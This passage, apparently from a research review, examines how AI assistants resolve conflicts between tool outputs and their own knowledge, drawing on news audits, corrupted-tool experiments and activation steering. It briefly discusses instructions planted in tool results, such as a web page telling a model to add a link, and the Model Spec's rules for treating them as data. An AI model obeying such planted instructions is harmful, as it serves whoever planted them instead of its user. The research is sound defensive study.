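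| Agnoli and colleagues | Can't separate | Shows missing support, but not its cause | Can't separate |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Can't separate | Labels claims that a cited page contradicts | Can't separate |

Checking an answer against its citations also doesn't show whether the cited pages are true. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* counts a claim as clear if a cited page literally supports it, so a summary that faithfully repeats a false page would pass.

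### When assistants reject a true result

Some assistants make the opposite mistake and repeat outdated information even when they have found, or could have found, the correct facts. In May 2025, more than six months after Donald Trump's re-election, Gemini told Radio France that a second term was still a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April 2025. In both cases, the model's training may have outweighed what it found, but BBC/EBU doesn't establish the cause.

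Gemini also told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts "have not been stuck in space" and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer, with no sources. Gemini may not have searched at all, so it may not have had a search result to reject.

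Suzgun and colleagues give the best estimate of how often models replace the evidence they have found with their own reasoning or earlier beliefs. They attribute 8.2% of the errors to this "inference override", which is 123 errors in 12,600 answers, or about 1%. The share was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 21.2% of its errors, or roughly 28 of its 2,100 answers. But Gemini's citations are redirect links that the researchers couldn't trace automatically, which makes it hard to check what the model had read.

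Even some of these overrides may be reasonable. The researchers describe a related pattern in which models replace a reported number with a standard one. The BBC had given the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure is 4,096 kilometres, or about 2,545 miles. A model that gave the usual figure was marked wrong, although its answer was arguably more precise.

Rejecting the news can't be the models' normal behaviour. They answered 89% to 97% of the questions about the United States and Canada correctly with search, compared with 51% to 61% without it, so they must have accepted many facts that they couldn't have learned in training.

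An assistant can also deny an event because its search finds nothing. When Perplexity found no reports about Musk's alleged salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, it concluded that, according to GPB, he hadn't made one, though GPB had neither confirmed nor denied the salute.

A mistake in the user's question can also lead an assistant to a wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions, for example by asking about the six survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the nine victims. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but gave the right final answer to only 46% of the questions.

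### What auditors would need

To identify the cause of an error, auditors need a record of what the search tool returned for each answer. Cited links are a poor substitute, because an assistant may leave out pages it read and cite others it didn't use. Dong and colleagues had this record in their search tests because they supplied the results themselves, as developers do when they test a deliberately broken search tool. Companies could provide the same record for their public products by releasing search logs for the audited questions.

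Audits are also hard to compare over time because the products change. ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, but had moved to GPT-5 by the time they published their results. Search indexes change too, and companies correct summaries after complaints. Someone who repeats an audit a month later can't tell whether a different result comes from the model, the search engine or the web.

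None of these audits uses a representative sample of the questions people ask. BBC/EBU comes closest because it started from real searches, but the organisers chose questions that most of the broadcasters had already covered, and assistants may do worse on subjects with fewer good sources. NewsGuard chooses falsehoods to test. The health questions averaged 44 words, longer than typical searches, although the main results held for shorter ones. Google may be right that few people ask questions like NPR's, but only the companies have the records to check.

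## How should a conflict between tool and model be resolved?

When a tool and a model disagree, the model should usually favour whichever is more likely to be right about that question. A calculator is the better source for a long multiplication, for example, while the model is probably the better source for the name of the first animal in orbit. This rule is hard to apply because a model rarely has a good estimate of how reliable its tool or its own answer is. If it can't determine which is more likely to be right and the answer matters, it should check again or give the user both answers.

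### The basic rule

Suppose a tool gives the right answer with probability $t$, and the model without the tool gives it with probability $m$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and that two wrong answers are never the same. A disagreement can then arise in three ways:

| Who is right | Probability | $m$ = 0.95, $t$ = 0.99 | $m$ = 0.95, $t$ = 0.80 |
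|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool | $t(1-m)$ | 4.95% | 4.0% |
| Only the model | $m(1-t)$ | 0.95% | 19.0% |
| Neither | $(1-t)(1-m)$ | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Any disagreement | Sum of the three | 5.95% | 24.0% |

Dividing each row by the last one gives its share of conflicts. When the tool that is right 99% of the time conflicts with this model, the tool is right in 83% of cases, the model in 16%, and neither in the remaining 1%. When the tool that is right 80% of the time conflicts with the model, the tool is right in only 17% of cases and the model in 79%.

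The tool is the better bet when

$$t(1-m) > m(1-t), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad t > m$$

When a model and a tool disagree, the more reliable one should take precedence, even if the difference in reliability is small. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time should override a tool that is right 80% of the time.

A conflict should also make the model less sure of the better tool's answer. The chance that this answer is wrong rises from 1% before the model compares answers to 17% after a disagreement. If a wrong answer would cost the user $1,000, a check that settles the matter is worth up to $10 before the disagreement and up to $168 after it. Most of the benefit of comparing answers comes from such checks. A model that follows the better tool in every conflict will be right 99% of the time, no more often than the tool alone.

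### Where the rule strains

The values of $t$ and $m$ should describe the question at hand, not an average over all questions. A search engine may be excellent on football scores and poor on drug doses. The result itself also carries information, which the model can include by comparing odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{only the tool is right})}{\Pr(\text{only the model is right})} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{m/(1-m)} \times L$$

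$L$ is how often a result of this sort appears when the tool is right, divided by how often it appears when the tool is wrong. With $t$ = 0.99 and $m$ = 0.95, the odds start at 5.2 to 1 in favour of the tool. A dose ten times the usual maximum might appear in one in 1,000 correct results and one in five wrong ones. If the tool returns such a dose, $L$ is 1/200 and the odds become 38 to 1 in favour of the model.

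This is how a model can reasonably reject one result from a tool it normally trusts. But the same reasoning can mislead it about news, because true reports of unusual events also look implausible. Gemini's denial that two astronauts had been stuck in space may have been such a mistake.

Age causes another problem. A model can be very confident in an answer that was correct when its training data ended, and nothing in that confidence reflects what has happened since. If $m_0$ is the chance that the answer was right at that point, $\tau$ is the time that has passed and $T$ is the average time between changes, a simple estimate is

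$$m(\tau) = m_0\,e^{-\tau/T}$$

Take an office that changes hands every eight years on average, and a model that was 99% reliable about its holder. Two years later, $m$ is only 0.77. A search tool that is right 90% of the time would have lost to the model by 11 to 1 at the start, but now wins by 2.7 to 1. The model may feel no less certain than before, so it needs to know today's date and ask whether the fact could have changed. (The estimate assumes that changes come at a steady rate. Elections don't, so a model that knows the election calendar could do better.)

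The assumption that errors are independent also fails. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o's memory answer and tool answer were both wrong on 13.6% of the questions, compared with about 4% if the errors had been independent. In most of the cases where both were wrong, the two answers agreed. Across all the questions where GPT-4o's two answers agreed, they were wrong 11% of the time.

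Some questions are hard for both methods, and the same model may misread a question in both runs. Cheng and colleagues add that, for little-known facts, the tool and the model can have the same outdated or mistaken information. Shared errors don't change which source to favour in a conflict, because the more reliable one is still right more often. But they leave no disagreement to prompt the model to check.

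Finally, one mistake may be much worse than the other. Suppose a tool gives a maximum dose of 45 mg, the model's own answer is 30 mg, and the odds are 5.2 to 1 that the tool is right. If an overdose would do ten times as much harm as too small a dose, 30 mg is still the safer answer. A good assistant would check the drug's official label, if it could, rather than rely on either figure.

### Four cases

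The table applies the rule to four kinds of question.

| Question | Follow the tool | Check again | Answer from own knowledge | Present both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | The sum is long and the model sent the right one | The result fails a quick test | The model has worked through a short sum and found the tool's error | Only if the question itself has two readings |
| Recent event | A reliable, dated report supports the result | Only one page reports it, or the pages are old | The search finds nothing relevant (with the date of the model's knowledge) | Reliable reports disagree |
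| Settled fact | Independent, reliable sources agree, or one explains a correction | A mistake would be costly | A lone page contradicts a well-known fact | Experts dispute the fact |
| Record only the tool can see | The value is possible and fits the other data | The value is impossible or out of line | Never for the value itself | Two records disagree and nothing settles it |

A model can often check an arithmetic result with less work than recalculating it would take. Suppose a calculator returns 4,142 for 47 × 86. The size is plausible and the last digit is right, but adding up the digits of each number until one digit is left shows an error. This gives 2 for 47 and 5 for 86. Their product, 10, reduces to 1, so the right answer must also reduce to 1. The calculator's result reduces to 2, so it is wrong. The right answer, 4,042, reduces to 1. The test misses some errors, such as swapped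 digits, so passing it doesn't prove that a result is right.

A calculator can also return an exact result for the wrong calculation. Cheng and colleagues recommend connecting models directly to exact calculation programs for mathematics. One of their examples is a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, for a total of 2 + 1 = 3 bolts. If the model misreads "half that much" as half a bolt and sends 2 + 0.5, the calculator will correctly return 2.5. A model should therefore check the query it sent before accepting or rejecting the result.

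A model can give some exact answers from memory. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of MD5 hashes, codes that a program computes from text. A model may give the hash of "hello" from memory because many programming tutorials print it. For the hash of "gremlin", it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a dedicated program.

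A model loses its main advantage on recent events, because it may have learned nothing about them in training. Its own answer can still be a reason to look more closely. If the model remembers one chancellor and a search result names another, it can look for a report that gives the date and circumstances of the change, since a different name alone doesn't explain the conflict. If the search finds nothing, the model should say that it couldn't confirm the event, not that the event didn't happen.

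For settled facts, a model should give more weight to its memory. A model that knows Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth shouldn't switch to Albert II because of one search result. But it should stay open to a source that explains why the usual answer is wrong, since such a source accounts for both answers. For little-known facts, Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing several external sources before answering. For the humanities and social sciences, where they found few conflicts, they suggest that always preferring memory or always preferring the tool may be enough. These are proposals rather than tested methods, and the second seems too simple. A model that always preferred its memory would name former officeholders as current ones, and a model that always preferred the tool would get a well-known date wrong because of one bad page.

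When only the tool has access to the record, as with a shop's revenue or a bank balance, $m$ is zero. Under the formula, the tool is then right with probability $t$, and otherwise neither the tool nor the model is right. The model's general knowledge may still show that a value is impossible, such as daily sales on 31 September, but it can't supply the right one. An assistant that replaces a suspicious balance with a more typical figure has made the figure up. It should instead query a second record or report the problem.

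### Presenting both answers

Two sources can disagree without either being wrong. Another example in the *Model Spec* concerns the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of an answer that uses a web search and gives about 6,972,807 as of January 2025. That figure comes from a website's adaptation of United Nations data. OpenAI disapproves of an answer from memory that gives the 2022 census figure, 6,109,644, as the current population, because the model's knowledge is probably out of date.

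The age of the census can't fully explain the gap, though. The two figures differ by 14%, and few countries grow that fast in about three years. The totals probably come from different methods. A better answer might read: "About 7 million, according to an estimate for January 2025 based on United Nations data. The 2022 census counted about 6.1 million." This leads with one figure but gives the source of each, which matters if the user is comparing Paraguay with a country whose population figure comes from a census.

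How the model explains a conflict should depend on its cause. If a source is out of date, the model can give the newer answer and mention when it changed. If the sources measure different things, the model should say what each one measures. If one source is wrong, a short correction is enough, and it is often needed only if the user is likely to come across the error. If experts disagree, the user needs their reasons as well as their conclusions.

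A model shouldn't treat all claims as equally good when it answers. On contested topics, OpenAI wants a model to describe the significant views fairly, cite reliable sources and give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality where there is no real dispute. By that standard, ten pages that copy one false story shouldn't get ten times the attention, and a single page about Albert II doesn't make Laika's flight controversial.

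OpenAI prefers everyday phrases such as "if my sources are correct" to percentages, unless the user or developer asks for numbers. This keeps the model from giving a precise figure it can't justify. But "I think" could mean anything from a slight leaning to near certainty. Giving the names and dates of the sources is often more useful, because the user can check them. If the user may know the missing fact, as with the shop owner who remembers a wholesale deal, asking them is better still.

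### What developers ask of their models

The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules set by OpenAI come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developer messages, user messages, and default guidelines. Tool messages have no authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking, called the chain of command, as a framework for deciding which instructions apply.

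Authority here means the right to give the model orders, which is separate from whether a source is truthful. If a web page tells the model to add a link to its answer, the model should treat the instruction as information about the page and leave the link out. If the same page gives a population figure, the chain of command doesn't determine whether the model should believe it.

There are exceptions even for instructions. When a user asks for a change to a program, the model may follow the notes that the programmers left in the project's files. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added this clarification in October 2025. The *Model Spec* lists four ways to treat an instruction in a tool result:

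- ignore it if it clearly has nothing to do with the task
- follow it if the user clearly intended that and the risk is low
- ask the user if it might be intended but could have serious side effects
- otherwise act on a best guess, and state the assumption and the uncertainty prominently in the final answer

To make this choice, the model should consider which tool produced the text, how trustworthy that tool is, and how much the user knows about the content and controls it. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool to judge this. These considerations concern instructions, but the same details would help the model judge facts. For example, if a developer wrote "these stock levels can be a day old" in a tool's description,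 the model would have part of what it needs to estimate $t$.

OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should mention its doubts when they would or should influence what the user does. This matters more when the model is less certain or a mistake would have serious consequences. The spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

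The ranking gives an order but no distances, so it can't decide a particular conflict by itself. Suppose the favoured answer is right with probability $p$. A needless hedge on a right answer costs the user $a$, and a hedge on a wrong answer saves the user $b$. Hedging then pays when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{b}{a} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example where the tool is right in 83% of conflicts, a hedge is worthwhile if it does at least about five times as much good when the answer is wrong as it does harm when the answer is right. That is likely for a tax return but not for a pub quiz.

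OpenAI also tells its models not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which it calls lying by omission. A model that received two conflicting revenue totals and confidently reported only one would seem to break this rule if the difference mattered. But a developer or user can override the rule with an explicit instruction. For example, a developer could tell the model to report database values without comment.

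These rules date from October 2025. According to the release notes, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both subjects are relevant to tool results because a search may contradict a claim in the user's question, and a model without a working search tool has a limit to report. The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

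Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes two ways to guide a model. A developer can encourage it to follow clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivate good judgement and sound values for it to apply in context. Anthropic's central aim for Claude's ethics reflects the second approach. It wants Claude to be a good and wise agent that handles real decisions with skill and nuance. Anthropic may also issue separate guidelines on matters such as tool integrations, which can give Claude context it lacks by default. These guidelines take priority over more general forms of helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution.

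OpenAI ranks instructions and then asks for common sense in applying the ranking to tools, while Anthropic starts with judgement and adds guidelines. The difference may be small when a tool's result conflicts with the model's memory. If the two give different population figures, a ranking of instructions can't determine which is correct, and a model with good judgement still needs to know how each source arrived at its figure.

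### Evidence first or judgement first?

One view is that a model should defer to its tools unless it has a strong reason not to. Tools fill gaps in a model's training, as the news test by Suzgun and colleagues showed for search. Errors in tool results are also easier to trace. If the shop's database is wrong, staff can find the faulty entry and fix it for everyone, but nobody can inspect the source of a figure that comes from a model's training. And a developer who builds an accounting assistant needs it to report what is in the accounts, even when a different figure would seem more plausible.

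Cheng and colleagues make the strongest case for deferring to tools. They call tool knowledge authoritative and write that a model "must accept outputs as-is". This fits poorly with their own list of the causes of conflict, which includes misinformation from tools and the model's misuse of them. A model that accepted every result would also accept bad results caused by its own badly written requests. The paper also describes tool results as dynamic and real-time, but a search tool can return a page from 2006.

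The opposing view is that a model should treat a tool result as one piece of evidence and weigh it against the rest of its information. Otherwise it will pass on errors it could have caught, and users who can't see the tool result can't catch them either. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, deferring to plausible false search results made models miss more than half of the questions they could have answered correctly on their own.

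Letting a model use its own judgement also has drawbacks. It may reject real news because the news contradicts its older training data, as Copilot seems to have done when it named Francis as the current pope after his death. Every user of that model is exposed to the same outdated information. If the model overrides a tool without saying so, the error is also hard to trace, because the tool's records will show the right value while the user has the wrong one.

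Much of the dispute turns on how well a model can tell good results from bad. Suppose it follows the tool by default but overrides it in some conflicts. Let $h$ be the share of the tool's mistakes that it overrides when its own answer is right, and $f$ the share of correct results that it overrides when its own answer is wrong. Judgement improves on pure deference if

$$h \cdot m(1-t) > f \cdot t(1-m), \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{t/(1-t)}{m/(1-m)}$$

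With $t$ = 0.99 and $m$ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 5.2. In 10,000 questions, the model would be right and the tool wrong 95 times, while the tool would be right and the model wrong 495 times. If the model caught 60% of those 95 tool mistakes, it would gain 57 right answers. It would have a net loss if it also rejected more than about 11.5% of the 495 correct results.

Kraishan's agents treated 58.8% of corrupted values and 26.8% of correct results as a problem, a ratio of 2.2. If agents overrode tools in conflicts at those rates, a model with $m$ = 0.95 would do better to defer to any tool that is right more than about 98% of the time, and to use its own judgement with less reliable ones. This threshold is rough, because Kraishan's figures cover all results, not just conflicts, and an agent that questions a result doesn't always reject it. But it suggests that one default for every tool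 would be a mistake, since it may be right to defer to a company's ledger but not to an open web search.

Telling the user about the conflict makes the choice of default less important, because the user can overrule the model, but the model still has to decide which answer to put first and which conflicts to mention. With $t$ = 0.99 and $m$ = 0.95, a model that mentioned every conflict would add a warning to about 6% of its answers, and the tool would be right in 83% of those cases. With the weaker tool, the share of answers with a warning would rise to 24%. Users who see that many warnings may stop reading them, so a model should warn only about conflicts that could change what the user does.

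## What makes models more critical of tool results?

Models become more critical of tool results when prompted to verify a suspicious result in a different way, but the effect is usually small. Reliability labels, extra training and changes to a model's internal activations have helped less, or less consistently. Checking the data a second time can undo nearly all the damage if the check returns correct data, but models usually repeat the error if the check returns it again.

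### Three prompts, three outcomes

Three experiments tested instructions about unreliable tools, and their results seem to disagree. Sun and colleagues added a disclaimer to their broken-calculator prompt that warned the model the tool can be wrong and asked it to check the tool's output. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

Kraishan told two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result matched what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points in the instruct model and 2.5 in the reasoning model, and both changes could be due to chance. For corrupted values, the detection rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

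Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of their models:

- Compare: before answering, compare the result with what you already know and with the constraints of the task.
- Verify: if the result conflicts with your knowledge or the task, make one check of a different kind instead of repeating the call.
- Disclose: if the evidence is inconsistent, give the user the competing claims and the basis for each.

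The table shows the average change from the original prompt, in percentage points. The adoption columns cover runs with false results, and the accuracy columns cover runs with correct ones.

| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 | −3.3 | −9.8 | −4.5 | −9.0 | +0.2 |
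| Verify | −4.0 | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −9.8 | +0.1 |
| Disclose | −2.9 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Yang and colleagues recommend the Verify instruction because it lowered the adoption of false results from all three tools and hardly affected accuracy when the tools worked. Agents given this instruction still adopted about 70% of the false search results.

The effects of these instructions varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the code executor, Verify cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate by 29.1 points and Compare cut it by only 7.1, while for GPT-5.4 mini the drops were 7.4 points with Verify and 25.1 with Compare. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on a smaller model from the same family. In the sub-agent test, Verify's average gain came almost entirely from GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer, and three of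 the other four models adopted slightly more false claims with the instruction than without it.

Disclose had the weakest effect on the adoption rate, but that is the wrong measure for Disclose because it doesn't show whether the agent warned the user.

### Length, wording or measurement?

Kraishan suggests that task length explains why these results differ from those with the broken calculator. Sun and colleagues' models were asked to judge one result, while Kraishan's agents had to notice a problem partway through a long task while following a plan. This explanation fits the size of the effects, which were large for a single sum, moderate when agents answered one question with their own tool calls, and close to zero over several requests.

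But task length can't be the whole explanation. ToolMaze also uses multi-step tasks, and a warning and an instruction to check results raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate after a temporary silent fault by 22 points. Short tasks don't guarantee a benefit either. Sun and colleagues also tested their disclaimer on a simulated household robot's object detector and the planner that chooses its next movement. These tools made mistakes of their own, and GPT-4o and Gemini only had to accept or reject one output at a time. The disclaimer changed the models' scores by between −2 and +6 points on a 100-point scale that combines missed errors and false alarms.

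The wording also differs. Sun and colleagues warned the model that the tool could be wrong. Kraishan asked for a check without saying that anything might be wrong or what to do about it. Verify named a specific action. More specific instructions may work better, as they did for the robot's planner. When Gemini answered without step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer alone raised its score from 49 to 55, while a checklist of possible failures raised it to 63. With the calculator, however, a checklist (sign, size, last digit, all digits) did about as well as the disclaimer.

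The choice of measurement seems to matter most. Every calculator result in the accuracy test was wrong, so a model could have ignored the tool without losing accuracy. Sun and colleagues ran a second test in which the model had to accept or reject each of 300 wrong and 300 correct results. The table compares the two tests for models that reasoned step by step.

| Model | Right answers with a broken calculator, without → with disclaimer | Right decisions to accept or reject, without → with disclaimer |
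|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% → 81% | 70% → 67% |
| GPT-4 | 86% → 89% | 96% → 97% |
| Command-R | 29% → 42% | 59% → 68% |
| Command-R+ | 60% → 84% | 73% → 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% → 95% | 95% → 96% |

The average gain falls from 15.4 points to 2.6, and GPT-3.5's gain of 35 points becomes a loss of 3, although the arithmetic and the disclaimer are the same. Sun and colleagues found that warnings made the smaller models reject far more results, including correct ones. So the disclaimer mostly made GPT-3.5 more likely to reject results, without making it better at telling good results from bad. The two tests also require different outputs, which may account for some of the difference.

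Kraishan's measure could also miss a real benefit because it records what an agent wrote just after a fault, while an instruction might change what the agent does about a problem it had already noticed. The Qwen models in the code executor test needed that kind of help, because their reasoning often contained the right number when their answer didn't. Kraishan also found no change in recovery, but corrupted values rarely affected the end state, so recovery had little room to improve.

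The three results conflict less than they seem to. The largest gain came from weaker models in a test that didn't penalise doubting correct results, and the null result came from one prompt and one family of models. To isolate the effect of task length, researchers would have to give the same models the same instruction in short and long tasks, and record both which problems the models detect and what they answer.

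### What the model can check against

An instruction to check a result helps only if the model has something better to check it against. With the broken calculator, the model could do the sum itself. In Yang and colleagues' search test, agents could find no page that contradicted the false answer, so the follow-up search prompted by Verify couldn't find the right one. The code executor's distortion was just as persistent, and an agent that detected it would still have to work out the answer itself.

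If the better evidence in these tests came mainly from the model's own knowledge, instructions should have helped most with questions that models can answer alone. The results partly fit this prediction. Under Compare, adoption of false search results fell from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for facts that change quickly. Under Verify, adoption of wrong numbers fell from 21.6% to 8.0% for addition, but only from 44.7% to 41.3% for powers. With the sub-agent, however, Compare lowered adoption by about four points both for papers that models could have seen in training and for papers published later.

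### Labels on tool results

The provider of a tool can also label results to indicate how much the model should trust them. Yang and colleagues labeled each false search result with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating (0.10, 0.50, 0.95, Low or High), and told six models to consider the label.

Agents adopted 70.3% of the false answers labelled Low and 74.9% of those labelled High. On questions where agents had seen the false answer under both labels, the gap was 4.4 points. All six models adopted fewer false answers labelled Low than High. With neither a label nor the extra instruction, agents adopted 75.4% of the false answers.

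The instruction to consider the labels may account for part of the labels' apparent effect. Adoption was slightly lower even with labels naming reputable sources (72.2% for Reuters), and when the researchers kept the labels but dropped the instruction, no label had a reliable average effect. The comparison between Low and High avoids this problem because both used the same instruction.

This was a hard test for labels because every result in a search carried the same one. An agent told that all its results were unreliable could only fall back on its own knowledge. A label might help more when a search returns both good and bad pages. However, the researchers labelled only false results, so the experiment doesn't show how many fewer questions agents would answer correctly if true results were mistakenly labelled Low.

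Providers would also need to know which results are unreliable. Sun and colleagues gave models a confidence score for each calculator result, and Command-R's decisions to accept or reject the results improved from 59% to 80%. But they computed the confidence scores by comparing each result with the right answer, which a real calculator can't do. Confidence scores for the robot's object detector didn't help. When the models were given them, GPT-4o's performance at judging the detector fell from 68 to 66, and Gemini's from 60 to 56.

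### Training a model to resist

Yang and colleagues also tried to train the habit into three models, using questions about facts and synthetic search results. They compared four methods:

- imitation: the model learns from 194 successful runs with correct search results
- imitation with resistance: the same runs plus 64 in which a model rejected a false result
- preference training: the model sees 327 pairs of responses to the same false result and learns to prefer the one that resists it
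- reward training: the model answers 452 questions, with correct results and with false ones, and earns a reward for each right answer

The table shows changes in percentage points on search questions that weren't in the training data. The first number in each cell is the change in accuracy when the search results are correct, and the second is the change in how often models adopt false results. The goal is to reduce adoption of false results without reducing accuracy.

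| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation with resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reward training | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and for two of them the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects. All the example runs came from Qwen3-30B, so the other two models had to imitate a different model's way of working, which may explain some of the damage.

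A fifth method, in which the smaller Gemma-4-12B learned from a teacher model's judgement of its answers, did even worse. The model's accuracy with correct tool results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

These small experiments show that examples of resistance aren't enough by themselves. For imitation and preference training, the researchers trained a small add-on to each model on a few hundred examples, so the results don't show what a developer could achieve with far more data during a model's main training.

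Training agents to recover from explicit tool failures has produced much larger gains. In *PALADIN* (2025), Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues inserted errors into recorded tool-use runs and trained agents to recover from them. Kraishan reports that this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

*PALADIN* trained agents on execution errors, in which a tool call fails. An agent can learn a routine for these cases, such as correcting the request or switching to another tool, and the failure signals when to start it. A plausible false value gives no such signal. The 66-point gain is therefore good evidence that training can teach recovery, but it doesn't show that the trained agents would notice a wrong total in a well-formed result.

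### Changing activations

A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Yang and colleagues tested whether the activations just after a code executor's first result can be used to tell if the result is wrong. They trained a simple classifier on runs in which the agent had accepted the result, correct or not. For each of three models, when the classifier scored one run with a correct result and one with a wrong result, it gave the wrong one the higher score at least 99.3% of the time.

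This means a trace of the error is present even when the agent repeats the wrong number. But a classifier can detect a difference that doesn't affect the model's answer, so this doesn't show that the model can use the trace.

The researchers used activation steering to test whether the difference can change behaviour. They averaged the difference into a single direction per model and added that direction to the activations while the agent worked on 100 new problems. The table shows the results without steering and with steering at low (0.25) and high (1) strength.

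| Model | Strength | Adopted the wrong number | Right answer despite the wrong number | Right answer with a working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | None | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | Low | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | High | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Low | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | High | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | 28% | 17% | 100% |
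| Gemma-4-31B | Low | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B | High | 23% | 10% | 24% |

With weak steering, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer of the tool's wrong numbers, gave more right answers, and did no worse when the tool worked. Strong steering nearly eliminated the adoption of wrong numbers, but only because the model stopped working properly. Of the 100 runs in which the tool returned wrong numbers, 38 ended without a usable answer.

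For Gemma-4-31B, the direction doesn't seem to represent doubt. Steering the opposite way at strength 0.5 left adoption at 29% but raised the share of correct answers from 17% to 36%. Anyone who uses steering to reduce adoption therefore also needs to measure correct answers, separately for each model.

### Looking twice

The remedies above try to change how the model treats the evidence it has, while checking again can give it new evidence. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built a set of tests called ToxicBench to find out when checking again works. An agent answers a question about a small table, such as which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with 450,000 dollars, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the store's name, so the agent sees "Store A, 450,000 dollars". The table itself stays the same, so an agent that looks at the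 rows again can find the correct store.

Each agent does every task twice, once with correct results and once with corrupted ones. Because the table, question and model stay the same, any consistent difference should come from the corrupted result. Tao and Yin also record separately what the agent did after the corruption:

- whether it checked, meaning that it took a new action that produced relevant evidence (writing "I have verified this" doesn't count)
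- whether its final answer matched the corrupted result
- whether it adopted that result without noticing or checking anything, or adopted it after a check

In the main test, a GPT model worked on 118 tasks in each of three software frameworks for agents. It completed 92% to 99% of them when the tool results were correct, and corrupted results lowered this rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. Depending on the framework, the agents adopted the corrupted result without noticing or checking anything in 26.7% to 52.9% of the runs where they received one.

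Tao and Yin then compared four methods of working with Claude Haiku 4.5. Three of them use two passes, and the final answer always comes from the second.

| Method | What the second pass receives | Success with corruption | Success without corruption | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | – | 0.89 | 0.99 | 16.9 s |
| Plain retry | Only the question | 1.00 | 0.99 | 35.9 s |
| Review | The first answer, with an instruction to check it against the data | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33.6 s |
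| Guarded check | As for the review, with a checklist in both passes | 0.97 | 0.98 | 39.8 s |

(The success rates without corruption combine the paper's separate figures for numerical tasks and tasks about labels and column meanings. The times are for runs with corruption.)

A plain retry, with no warning or request to verify anything, did best, but its lead over the guarded check was three tasks and could be due to chance. The review's low score may be a scoring problem. The automatic scorer gave it 0.80 when tool results were corrupted, but people who judged 20 tasks gave it 1.00, the same as the retry. They also found no errors by any method when the results were correct. The gain from a second pass looks better supported, because the same people gave one pass only 0.80.

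The plain retry did so well largely because the corruption happened only once per task, usually in the first pass. Later calls returned correct results, so the model could read the right answer in the second pass whether or not it had detected the error. If the fault were persistent, the retry would run into the same error again.

### Why better evidence decides the outcome

Tao and Yin tested this with 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. In the first stage, each agent received an average, sum or count that was about 25% too high or too low, and all 24 agents gave the wrong value as their answer. In the second stage, the agent got a fresh result for the same quantity. A "review" continued from the earlier conversation, while a "retry" started again without it. They ran each twice per question.

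| Fresh result in the second stage | Right answers after a retry | Right answers after a review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Corrupted in the same way | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

When the evidence was correct, all but one agent recovered, and the earlier wrong answer didn't impair the reviews. The exception ran out of requests while paging through the raw data. No agent recovered when the evidence was corrupted, although all had received a general warning that tool results might be inaccurate.

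A simple product captures the logic. For a question that the model can't answer alone, the chance of recovery is

$$R = c \cdot a \cdot u$$

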